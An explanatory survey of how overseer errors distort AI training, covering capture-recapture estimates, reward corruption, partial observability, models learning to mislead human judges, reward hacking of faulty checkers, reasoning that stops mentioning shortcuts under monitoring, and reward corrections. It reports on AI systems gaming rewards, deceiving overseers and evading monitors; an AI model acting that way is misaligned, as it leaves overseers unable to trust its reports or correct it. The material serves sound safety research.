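Biologists estimate how many animals they have not seen by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later counting how many marked animals are in a second catch. El Emam and Laitenberger explain that software engineers use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many defects an inspection has missed and decide whether to inspect again. The survey *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates this use to 1992.

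Suppose two reviewers check a long AI-written report. One finds 60 faults, the other finds 50, and 30 faults are on both lists. The second reviewer found 30 of the first reviewer's 60, or half. If she finds half of all faults, her 50 imply a total of 100:

60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the reviewers found 80 different faults, so about 20 seem to remain. If there are also 50 faults that neither reviewer could find, such as false descriptions of documents they can't access, the two lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 100. The true total is then 150, and 70 faults remain.

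The estimate can be far too low even if every fault has some chance of being found. Suppose a report has 50 easy faults, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 50 faults, and 41 of these are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. Together the reviewers found 59 different faults, so the estimate implies that about two remain, when in fact 41 do. This can happen without the reviewers copying each other, as long as they find the same faults difficult to spot.

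Agreement scores have the same weakness. A common one, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, a labeler approved 800, of which 100 contained errors she did not notice. A second labeler who missed the same errors would give the same verdicts, and κ would be 1, the highest possible score. A third labeler who noticed all the errors would reject those 100 answers and agree with each of the other two on 90% of answers. Chance agreement would be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, so her κ with each of them would be about 0.74. Developers who kept only the labelers with the highest agreement would drop the most accurate one.

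### Wants, mistakes and corrupted rewards

Even a complete record of an overseer's behavior, including her verdicts, does not reveal what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents her wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and contains all her skills and biases. An observer sees only the actions. For any reward function, some planner produces exactly those actions, so the actions cannot show which reward function is hers.

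If a labeler approves false citations, her verdicts fit at least three explanations. She may want accurate answers but be unable to spot the errors. She may like false citations and be very good at finding them. Or she may want nothing in particular and approve them out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation also fails. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the wants and the planner. The explanation "she wants to do whatever she does" is among the simplest, since it requires little more than a description of her behavior. Reversing both the wants and the planner in a sensible explanation adds almost nothing to its length, so "she wants accuracy and pursues it fairly well" is about as simple as "she hates accuracy and consistently acts against her own wishes".

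These results hold only for programming languages that are "reasonable" in a sense that depends partly on intuition, and it is a conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. People also infer each other's wants every day, often successfully. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people share assumptions about rational behavior that they did not learn from observation alone. The labeler's verdicts don't establish that she would have rejected the answer if she had known the citation was false, though it is reasonable to assume so. Asking her would be sensible, but her reply is more behavior, and trusting it requires the further assumption that she means what she says.

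A similar problem arises for a machine that receives faulty rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the robot observes a reward of 0.9. The true reward may be 0.9, if the sensor is accurate, or 0.1, if the sensor reverses the scale. Every possible world has a mirrored one with the opposite true rewards and the same observations.

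The robot receives the same data in both worlds, so it has to act the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every time step, so a higher reward in one means a lower reward in the other. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much less reward a robot gets than one that knew the true rewards. They prove that the worst-case regret of any strategy is at least half the largest regret that any strategy could have.

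They do not find this surprising, because the theorem allows every kind of corruption. So they also considered worlds in which only a few situations have corrupted rewards. They tested an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true one, which is how verdicts should be treated on the evidential reading. In the worst case, the agent still loses almost all the reward it could have earned. If corruption could affect any of 10 situations, it can lose 0.9 points of a possible 1 at every step. It cannot learn which rewards are corrupt, so it may settle on a situation with a corrupted reward. Treating a signal as evidence is therefore not enough without some information about where the signal fails.

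Everitt and colleagues prove that learning becomes possible if the agent can observe each situation's reward from elsewhere. It needs either one viewpoint known to be reliable or more than 2q viewpoints of which at most q are corrupt, so that a majority is always right. By the same reasoning, three labelers' verdicts settle a question if at most one can be wrong. A shared error violates that condition, and no one can tell from the verdicts alone whether it holds. As Everitt and colleagues note, an agent can't distinguish a world without corruption from one in which everything is corrupt in a consistent way.

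### When the overseer sees only part of the work

Some shared errors have a specific cause, which developers might be able to model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies overseers who see only part of what an AI system did. In its example, an AI assistant installs software and the overseer reads a log. The assistant can hide error messages, so the log may look clean even if the installation failed. The overseer judges each log by the value she expects, given what she thinks happened.

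If she could see everything, her choices would determine the true value of each course of events up to a constant, which is the case b = 0. With a partial view, standard training learns how good the work looks to her. Lang and colleagues then asked whether developers could recover the true values if they knew exactly what she believes when she sees each log. The answer depends on what they call the ambiguity:

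ambiguity = ker B ∩ im Γ

B is a table of her beliefs, with a row for each log she might see and a column for each course of events. Each entry is the probability she gives to those events when she sees that log. The kernel, ker B, contains every change to the true values that leaves all her expectations the same. The image, im Γ, contains every change that can arise from changing the rewards of individual states. The intersection, ker B ∩ im Γ, contains the changes that are in both sets, which no verdict can reveal. If the only such change is zero, the verdicts and the belief model together determine the true values up to a constant.

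In one of their examples, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. Suppose the overseer thinks both settings are equally likely and behaves as if that log were worth 5 points. The true values could be 5 for each setting, or 0 for the open installation and 10 for the one that hides errors. Developers who settled on 0 and 10 would train the assistant to hide errors, even though their model of the overseer's beliefs was correct.

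In another example, the assistant can choose between a log that shows nothing after a successful installation and a long, detailed one that the overseer dislikes reading. Her verdicts rule out every change except those that no rewards for individual states could produce. The ambiguity is therefore zero, and the belief model is enough.

Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated overseer, in four settings total. Standard training never found the best behavior. Training that used the belief model found it in three settings, but one of those successes was luck, because the theory predicted that some ambiguity remained there. They also proved that if the ambiguity is zero, small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the inferred values.

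Real overseers don't assign probabilities to every possible course of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes their beliefs in terms of features, such as whether code is valid or contains a security vulnerability. In one example, an overseer rates four pieces of code and doesn't notice that one has a vulnerability. Since she never believes she is looking at a vulnerability, her ratings don't show what she thinks of vulnerabilities, and a reward that favors them would fit her ratings perfectly.

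Adding one piece of code whose vulnerability she notices removes the ambiguity. Suppose she rates this code at −4, and rates otherwise identical code that she thinks is safe at 1. A vulnerability she notices therefore lowers her rating by 5 points. If the code she rated at 1 has a vulnerability that she overlooked, its corrected value is also −4.

This calculation requires someone to know that the vulnerability is there. A model of the overseer's beliefs records only that she saw none, which would also be true if the code were safe. Lang and Forré assume the actual features are known and make a preliminary proposal to obtain them from the internal representations of a large AI model. That could work if those representations track vulnerabilities more reliably than the overseer does.

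Beliefs are also hard to measure because they can change. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found that labelers' preferences depended on how capable they thought the AI was, and that priming labelers could change both their beliefs and their preferences. A labeler who trusts a self-driving car may prefer a short road along a cliff, while one who doubts it may prefer a longer, safer road. A belief model fitted to one group of labelers may therefore be wrong for another group, or for the same people after they read new instructions.

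### What can break the tie

To separate r* from b, developers need information that does not contain the same bias. One source is an independent check, which is a way of testing an output that does not share the overseer's mistakes. If the check measures r* plus an unrelated error that averages zero, developers can estimate b by subtracting the check's results from the overseers' scores and averaging the differences.

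In a machine-checked proof, a program verifies every step of a mathematical argument, so a persuasive style has no effect on the result. The developers still have to assume that the checking program works. They also have to assume that the formal statement means what they intended, because the program would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Other checks can be less independent than they look. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a different kind of automated judge, and found that the two kinds made correlated errors. Possible causes include similar training, overly literal reading and a shared reluctance to give top grades, but the data did not show which mattered. Using a different technology or supplier therefore doesn't establish independence. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of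 examples with trusted labels. This works only if those labels do not contain the same errors.

Later outcomes are another source of evidence. Approved code may crash, or a judge may find that a cited decision doesn't support the argument. Developers then have to assume that the outcome reflects the quality of the output rather than luck or someone else's mistake. Some faults also never cause a failure that developers could observe. Outcomes usually exist only for outputs that people used, so a wrongful rejection may never be discovered.

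Showing the overseer more can help if their error comes from missing information. Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap verdicts based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on everything the AI did. This assumes that the additional material shows the fault and that the overseer can understand it, but someone who can't follow a difficult proof gains little from seeing its complete text.

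Finally, developers may know how often the overseer errs. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, relate the share of answers that people approve to the share that are correct:

approval rate = s × θ + α × (1 − θ)

Here θ is the share of correct answers, s is the probability that an overseer approves a correct answer, and α is the probability that she approves a faulty one. The labeler in the example of 1,000 answers approves every correct answer, so s = 1. Her approval rate of 80% fits many combinations of the other two numbers:

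| Answers that are correct (θ) | Faulty answers she approves (α) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 80% |
| 70% | 33% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% | 80% |

If the developers know that α is one third, they can solve the equation:

θ = (0.8 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.7

Developers cannot learn α from the labeler's approvals alone. They have to measure it on answers that someone else has already checked for correctness, then assume she errs at the same rate on new ones. That assumption fails if the test answers contain mostly obvious faults. Developers still need this measurement if they use an AI judge. As Choi and colleagues point out, if the judge is calibrated on uncorrected human labels, its estimated error rates describe how often it disagrees with people, not how often it is wrong. Even a correct value of α shows only that about 100 of the labeler's 800 approvals are wrongful, not which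 ones.

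## What training does with errors the overseer cannot see

The labeler in the example of 1,000 answers approves a third of the faulty ones. Developers who measure that rate before training can't rely on it afterwards, because training changes which faulty answers the model gives.

### The 1,000 answers after training

Suppose the original mix of 70% correct answers, 20% seen errors and 10% unseen errors is the same for every question, and that approved answers earn a reward of 1 and rejected ones earn 0. The formula for the best policy then multiplies the probability of every approved answer by the same factor, whether or not the answer is correct.

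With β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000 times as large as the one for rejected answers. The rejected answers almost disappear, which leaves 70 correct answers for every 10 with unseen errors:

correct share = 70 / (70 + 10) = 87.5%

The error rate has fallen from 30% to 12.5%, which is a real improvement. But the labeler used to notice two thirds of the errors and now notices none. Unseen errors have also risen slightly, from 10% of all answers to 12.5%.

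Her approval rate is now 100%. The last section's formula estimates the share of correct answers from this rate and α, the probability that she approves a faulty answer. With the old α of one third, the estimate is (1 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 1, which misleadingly suggests that the model is always right. The labeler is as careful as before, but she would approve every faulty answer the model still gives, so α has risen to 1. The formula then divides zero by zero, and her approvals no longer contain any information about accuracy.

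### A small bonus for confidence

The result is much worse if faulty answers score slightly higher than correct ones. Suppose the correct answers admit some doubt and score 0.9, while the answers with unseen errors sound certain and score 1.0. Visibly faulty answers score 0. With β = 0.05, the three kinds of answer have these weights:

- correct: 0.7 × exp(0.9/0.05) ≈ 46.0 million
- unseen errors: 0.1 × exp(1.0/0.05) ≈ 48.5 million
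- seen errors: 0.2 × exp(0) = 0.2

The correct share is 46.0 / (46.0 + 48.5), or about 49%. Training has made the model less accurate but raised its average score from 0.73 to 0.95.

Smaller values of β mean stronger optimization:

| β | Correct | Unseen errors | Seen errors | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 0.73 |
| 1 | 78.5% | 12.4% | 9.1% | 0.83 |
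| 0.35 | 82.5% | 15.7% | 1.8% | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 72.0% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 0.93 |
| 0.05 | 48.6% | 51.4% | 0.0% | 0.95 |
| 0.02 | 4.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 1.00 |

Accuracy rises at first because training removes the visible faults. Once few of those are left, the main remaining difference in score between answers is the 0.1 points for confidence, and accuracy falls. The score rises throughout, so developers who watch only the score can't tell when to stop. The best value of β in this example is about 0.35, but developers would need to know which answers are correct to find it.

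Developers often stop training before it gets this far. Training also changes a model's general habits rather than adjusting the probability of each answer separately. If a confident tone gets more reward on some questions, the model may adopt it on others, including those where it used to express justified doubt.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the verdict

A model may have information that the labeler lacks. For example, its training data may have included the court decision that an answer misdescribes. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, named the problem of getting a model to report such information "eliciting latent knowledge". The problem is difficult partly because a model can learn to predict what a person would believe and report that instead. Researchers call such a model a "human simulator".

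Suppose the model now has to state whether each of the 1,000 answers is correct, and its internal information is good enough to identify all 300 faulty ones. The labeler approves a statement if it matches her own belief. If the model reports the truth, she agrees about the 700 correct answers and 200 of the faulty ones but thinks the model is mistaken about the other 100, so it gets 900 approvals. A human simulator calls only the 200 visibly faulty answers faulty, and gets 1,000.

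On 900 answers, both strategies produce the same statement and earn the same reward. On the other 100, every verdict favors the simulator. Truthful reporting can never earn more than the simulator under this rule, because the reward measures agreement with the labeler's belief, which is what the simulator predicts.

If the developers could identify the 100 answers and remove them, the two strategies would tie, and the verdicts would push the model toward neither simulation nor the truth. The result might depend on which strategy is easier to learn. Predicting a person's beliefs could be hard for a small model, but large language models learn a great deal about what people believe from the text they train on.

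An important exception is that a truthful statement can change the labeler's mind, for example when the model names the paragraph of the court decision that contradicts the answer and she has time to read it. The model then earns the higher reward for telling the truth. Proposals to have AI models debate each other in front of a judge depend on this effect. The problem remains for errors she wouldn't recognize even after someone pointed them out.

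None of this requires a model that intends to deceive anyone. Training strengthens whatever earns approval.

### An experiment with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary preference training has this effect on real people. The study used models with about 7 billion parameters, far weaker than current ones, and two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program that had to pass a set of tests, 34 on average.

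For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and another on human judgments of similar arguments. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. The researchers meant this to imitate human judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

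People then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which. The 35 judges of the reading task had three minutes per question, and the 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval rate | Wrongful approvals before | Wrongful approvals after |
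|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns give the share of wrong outputs that people approved, for questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose in all three cases, while accuracy barely changed. The judges put in no less effort, spending slightly more time on the later programs (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. The flawed reward therefore seems to have caused the problem.

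In the reading task, the untrained model often contradicted itself or invented evidence that made little sense. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In the programming task, training made the model's programs harder to read, so the judges had to rely more on their own tests. Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all of a judge's three to five tests, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but passed every test the judge tried. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the judge's first test.

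The judges approved more wrong programs, although the model had never seen their tests. This looks like the behavior of a human simulator, but it also has a simpler explanation. Training rewarded programs that handled easy cases, and people also tend to write easy tests, so a model could pass those tests by learning to handle easy cases and neglect difficult ones, without representing what anyone believes.

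The time limits also matter, because a professional programmer with a day to spend would have caught more of these bugs. But many labelers also work quickly. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who check a few outputs by hand can be misled in the same way as the judges.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

An automatic checker can also make errors that a model learns to exploit. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They took a checker that was always right, added one kind of error at a time, and trained two models with each version. Because they knew the correct sums, they could track the models' true accuracy throughout.

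| What the checker does | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Makes no errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Approves half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Approves answers within 10% of the correct sum | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Approves any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
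| Approves any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Each percentage is the share of new sums that a model got right on a single attempt. Random errors and wrongful rejections mostly delayed learning, though one of them lowered OLMo's final accuracy by 13.5 points. Predictable wrongful approvals did much more damage. With some of them, accuracy rose and then plateaued, and with "python" it collapsed.

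The plateau follows from the way the method compares answers. The model gives four answers to each sum, and training strengthens those that earn more than the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

When all four answers earn the same reward, the numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Once the models put "Certainly" at the start of nearly every answer, the checker approved nearly all of them, and training stalled.

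"Certainly" did no further harm because the model could add it to a normal calculation. The word "python" led the models to write code they couldn't run and then invent a result. Ordinary calculation initially succeeded only about one time in five, whereas an answer with "python" always earned the reward, so training replaced ordinary calculation with this useless method.

Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger. A trigger is the feature that makes the checker approve an answer. They computed every answer's advantage using the correct rewards, then averaged it over the answers that contained the trigger. A positive result means answers with the trigger are better than average. They repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases. When they rewarded "to the result", a common phrase in correct calculations, accuracy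 levelled off at 68%. Rewarding "reason step by", which came from the instructions, led the model to repeat the instructions instead of answering, and accuracy fell to 2%.

Developers can't predict these outcomes from the checker's initial error rate. In one test, the checker approved wrong answers that were slightly above or below the correct sum. When the researchers limited these approvals to one side of the sum, the checker made fewer errors at first, but the models ended up less accurate. A likely reason is that the remaining errors all pushed the models' estimates in the same direction.

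The researchers planted these errors, but models also learn to exploit errors that nobody planted. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checkers. In one study, the language model acting as judge tended to approve answers that began like reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the judge sometimes approved empty answers.

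A judge's errors can also become more frequent during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a medical experiment in which a weak model judge graded answers against a rubric. As training went on, the judge marked more criteria as met, and the share of these new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

### Errors that do less harm

Errors can do much less harm when they are random. Suppose the labeler in the first example still approves a third of the faulty answers, but at random, regardless of the kind of fault. A faulty answer then receives an average reward of 1/3, and a correct one receives 1. With β = 0.1, the formula gives an accuracy of over 99.9%, compared with 87.5% when she misses the same faults every time.

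With random errors, the checker's verdicts still point in the right direction on average. A standard measure of how strongly they do so is

J = 1 − wrongful approval rate − wrongful rejection rate

For this labeler, J is 1 − 1/3 − 0, or 2/3. In the simplest theory, that makes the training signal two thirds as strong as it would be without errors. The model learns nothing if J is 0 and learns the wrong thing if J is negative.

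Experiments partly support this. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, so J was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was higher. In another study, random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Details of the training method, such as a fixed budget and a penalty for drift, may partly explain the large losses.

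Consistent errors can be fairly harmless too, if the model can't produce the trigger often enough to benefit from it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the tests for some programming exercises accepted wrong code. This raised the reward during training by about 8 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2, and the amount of wrongly approved code did not grow over 800 training steps. Egashira and colleagues found that the "python" error did almost no harm when it applied only half the time, and had no effect on a model that never wrote the word.

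By contrast, the models in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment did exploit weak tests, possibly because the gap in the tests was easy to predict. The reward always covered the simplest cases. If the gaps differ between exercises, a model has no general strategy for exploiting them.

Wrongful rejections mostly slow training because they remove rewards for good answers without rewarding bad ones. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 38.5% of 226,000 mathematics answers rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. The checker often rejected them because of differences in formatting or notation. During training, it found no correct answer for half of the questions, while language models that rechecked the answers found none for 35%. The model being trained learns nothing from a question when all its answers earn zero, so learning slowed, especially at the start.

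Models can sometimes avoid wrongful rejections altogether. When Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and eventually did well. OLMo kept answering in English but inserted repeated words that caused errors in the language-detection software.

It is unclear how far this reassurance extends to human verdicts. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. People's errors are also often predictable. If labelers reward confidence or don't look up citations, a language model can easily sound more confident and add more citations.

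### Shortcuts that the model stops mentioning

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which can reveal errors that the answer conceals. For example, a model may write that it will make a program recognize the test cases instead of solving the problem. Such shortcuts are known as reward hacking. Penalizing a model for planning one can teach it to stop mentioning the shortcut but still take it.

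Google observed something similar when it studied the effect of training on a model's written reasoning in a small run that was not part of any production model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

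If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement.

In a comparable Google run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change, although the comparison covers only two runs.

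Keeping such pressure off the reasoning may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with open models that learned to hack their tests. When training included a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the models cheated while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. This may be because the penalty also covers the reasoning. The starting model rarely writes about cheating, so honest-sounding reasoning keeps the penalty low.

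Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, describes the general incentive. An AI agent earns a reward for completing a task and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Breaking the rule pays when

extra reward from breaking it > probability of detection × penalty

Suppose success is worth 1 point, the penalty is 2 points, and breaking the rule raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%. Breaking the rule then adds 0.4 points of expected reward before the penalty, so it increases the expected reward overall if the monitor detects it less than 20% of the time. A better monitor or a larger penalty helps, but Baum argues that further training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor. The agent might instead learn to follow the rules only in situations that resemble safety training.

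This argument shows what training favors, but not how often models learn it. Researchers are starting to measure that. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring how much each training pressure contributes to making a trait more or less common.

### Errors in automated research

Unseen errors are especially worrying in AI safety research, which developers increasingly hope to automate. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to establish that the next is safe. They argue that the plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

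The argument concerns tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people judge badly in systematic ways, such as deciding what a model's behavior in a test implies about its behavior in the real world. Agents that learn from human feedback on such tasks learn to produce research that looks right to reviewers. Training removes the errors that reviewers catch, so the errors that remain are mostly of the kinds reviewers are worst at noticing, as in the example of the 1,000 answers.

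Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers also write for reviewers and make mistakes that reviewers miss, but they expect the problem to be worse for AI, partly because training optimizes AI research more strongly for approval. They also expect agents to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. In their example, an agent testing whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to that model. Agents may also produce more work than people can check carefully, or rely on arguments that no human can follow.

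Even correct papers can lead to a false conclusion if their uncertainties are related. Suppose ten papers each find that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, all ten would be wrong about once in 10 million cases. But if they would all be wrong whenever one shared assumption is false, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. Agents with the same training are likely to share such assumptions.

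In most sciences, later work exposes many of these mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on this process, because the first clear sign of a mistake could be a dangerous system already in use. Their argument applies most strongly to errors that appear only in deployment. Researchers can still find many others by repeating experiments or testing their methods on weaker models.

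The argument is a prediction, and the evidence so far is mixed. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible programming tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. They acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, so these figures show that models make serious errors but not that the errors gather where reviewers are weakest. More recently, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is encouraging if they really cheat less, but more of their cheating may be going unnoticed. To tell the difference, researchers need tasks where they can establish what the model did without relying on its own account or a reviewer's impression.

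## Training methods that treat verdicts as fallible

Developers who know how often an overseer errs can use that rate to estimate the verdict a perfect overseer would have given, then reward the model based on that estimate instead of the raw verdict.

### Correcting the reward

Let v be the verdict, which is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, and let t be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is faulty. The wrongful-approval rate e₁ is the share of faulty answers that the overseer approves, and the wrongful-rejection rate e₂ is the share of correct answers that she rejects. Correct answers then receive an average verdict of 1 − e₂, and faulty ones receive e₁. One equation covers both cases:

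average v = e₁ + (1 − e₁ − e₂) × t

Solving for t, with the actual verdict in place of the average, gives the corrected reward:

corrected reward = (v − e₁) / (1 − e₁ − e₂)

For example, if e₁ = 0.2 and e₂ = 0.1, an approved answer receives a reward of 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and a rejected answer receives −0.2/0.7, or about −0.29. Correct answers are approved nine times out of ten, so their average reward is 1. The average for faulty answers is 0. Individual rewards can still be wrong, but these averages match those a perfect overseer would produce. The denominator is J, the last section's measure of how strongly verdicts favor correct answers over faulty ones, and the formula is undefined if J is 0.

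In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) took this correction from earlier work on classifiers that learn from mislabeled examples and applied it to reinforcement learning.

The correction can help when errors are random. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, the labeler approves a third of its faulty answers at random, and β is 0.5. With perfect verdicts, the formula for the best policy gives an accuracy of 94.5%. With the labeler's raw verdicts it gives 89.8%, and the correction restores the 94.5%. But the correction only widens the gap between an approval and a rejection from 1 to 1.5, so the developers could get the same result by lowering β to 0.33. Egashira and colleagues similarly describe one published correction as effectively a change in the learning rate (the size of the training steps).

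Researchers disagree about whether random errors lower the final accuracy. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed a simplified model of training and proved that such errors slow learning but don't change the final accuracy, as long as J is positive. Their result assumes no penalty for drifting from the starting model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that random errors do lower the final accuracy when there is such a penalty, as in the example. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested two small models on school mathematics and found that the loss of accuracy persisted even with many more generated answers per question.

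Some training methods, including the one in the last section, cancel the correction. That method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the overseer approves two of four answers, the raw rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 become 1, 1, −1 and −1. With e₁ = 1/3 and e₂ = 0, the corrected rewards are 1, 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which also become 1, 1, −1 and −1. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore drop the division, or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation under perfect verdicts.

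They tested this with existing reward models as overseers. To measure the error rates in mathematics, they set aside a fifth of the training problems and altered the numbers in half of the correct answers. One reward model approved only 2% of the altered answers but rejected 39% of the correct ones. Correcting for these errors raised the accuracy of a small language model from 52.5% to 59.2%. In programming, where another reward model approved 53% of the faulty answers, the gains were at most 1.5 points. Altered numbers may also be easier to notice than a model's natural mistakes, which would make the measured e₁ too low.

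### Why average error rates miss unseen errors

In the example of the 1,000 answers, e₁ is 1/3 and e₂ is 0. An approval gets (1 − 1/3) / (2/3) = 1, and a rejection gets (0 − 1/3) / (2/3) = −0.5.

| Answers | Number | Raw reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 1 | 1 |
| Seen errors | 200 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Unseen errors | 100 | 1 | 1 |

The formula brings the average reward for the 300 faulty answers to (100 × 1 − 200 × 0.5) / 300 = 0, as intended, by lowering the reward for the seen errors. Unseen errors still get the same reward as correct answers, so training still ends with 12.5% unseen errors. Any formula that uses only the verdict and fixed error rates will give all 800 approved answers the same reward.

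The correction can even lower accuracy. In the last section's second example, correct answers scored 0.9, confident answers with unseen errors scored 1.0, and answers with seen errors scored 0. If these scores are approval rates, then e₁ is 1/3 and e₂ is 0.1, and the correction multiplies every difference in reward by 1/(1 − 1/3 − 0.1), or about 1.76. With β = 0.1, this lowers the final accuracy from 72% to about 55%, because it also increases the extra reward that confident answers with unseen errors get over correct ones.

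More specific error rates could help. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 answers cite a court decision, half of those are faulty, and the labeler approves them all. The 100 faulty answers are her unseen errors. A lawyer who checks a sample could discover that the labeler's approval does not indicate whether an answer with a citation is correct. The developers could then reward each answer with its probability of being correct, which is 0.5 for answers with citations, 1 for other approved answers and 0 for rejected ones. With β = 0.1, accuracy would rise to 99.9%. However, the model would almost stop citing court decisions, because the 100 accurate citations lose reward along with the 100 false ones. Like the belief models discussed earlier, this approach needs information from outside the verdicts, in this case from the lawyer.

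Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that a similar correction failed when errors depended on the question. They trained a mathematics model on problems where half of the reference answers were mistakes the same model had made before training. On a problem with a wrong reference, the checker rejects the right answer and approves a particular wrong one, so the average error rates don't fit either group of problems. Even when given the true error rates, the correction method did not consistently beat ordinary training on the same data. It was also at least 3% less accurate than training on correct references, as were four other methods meant to make training more robust.

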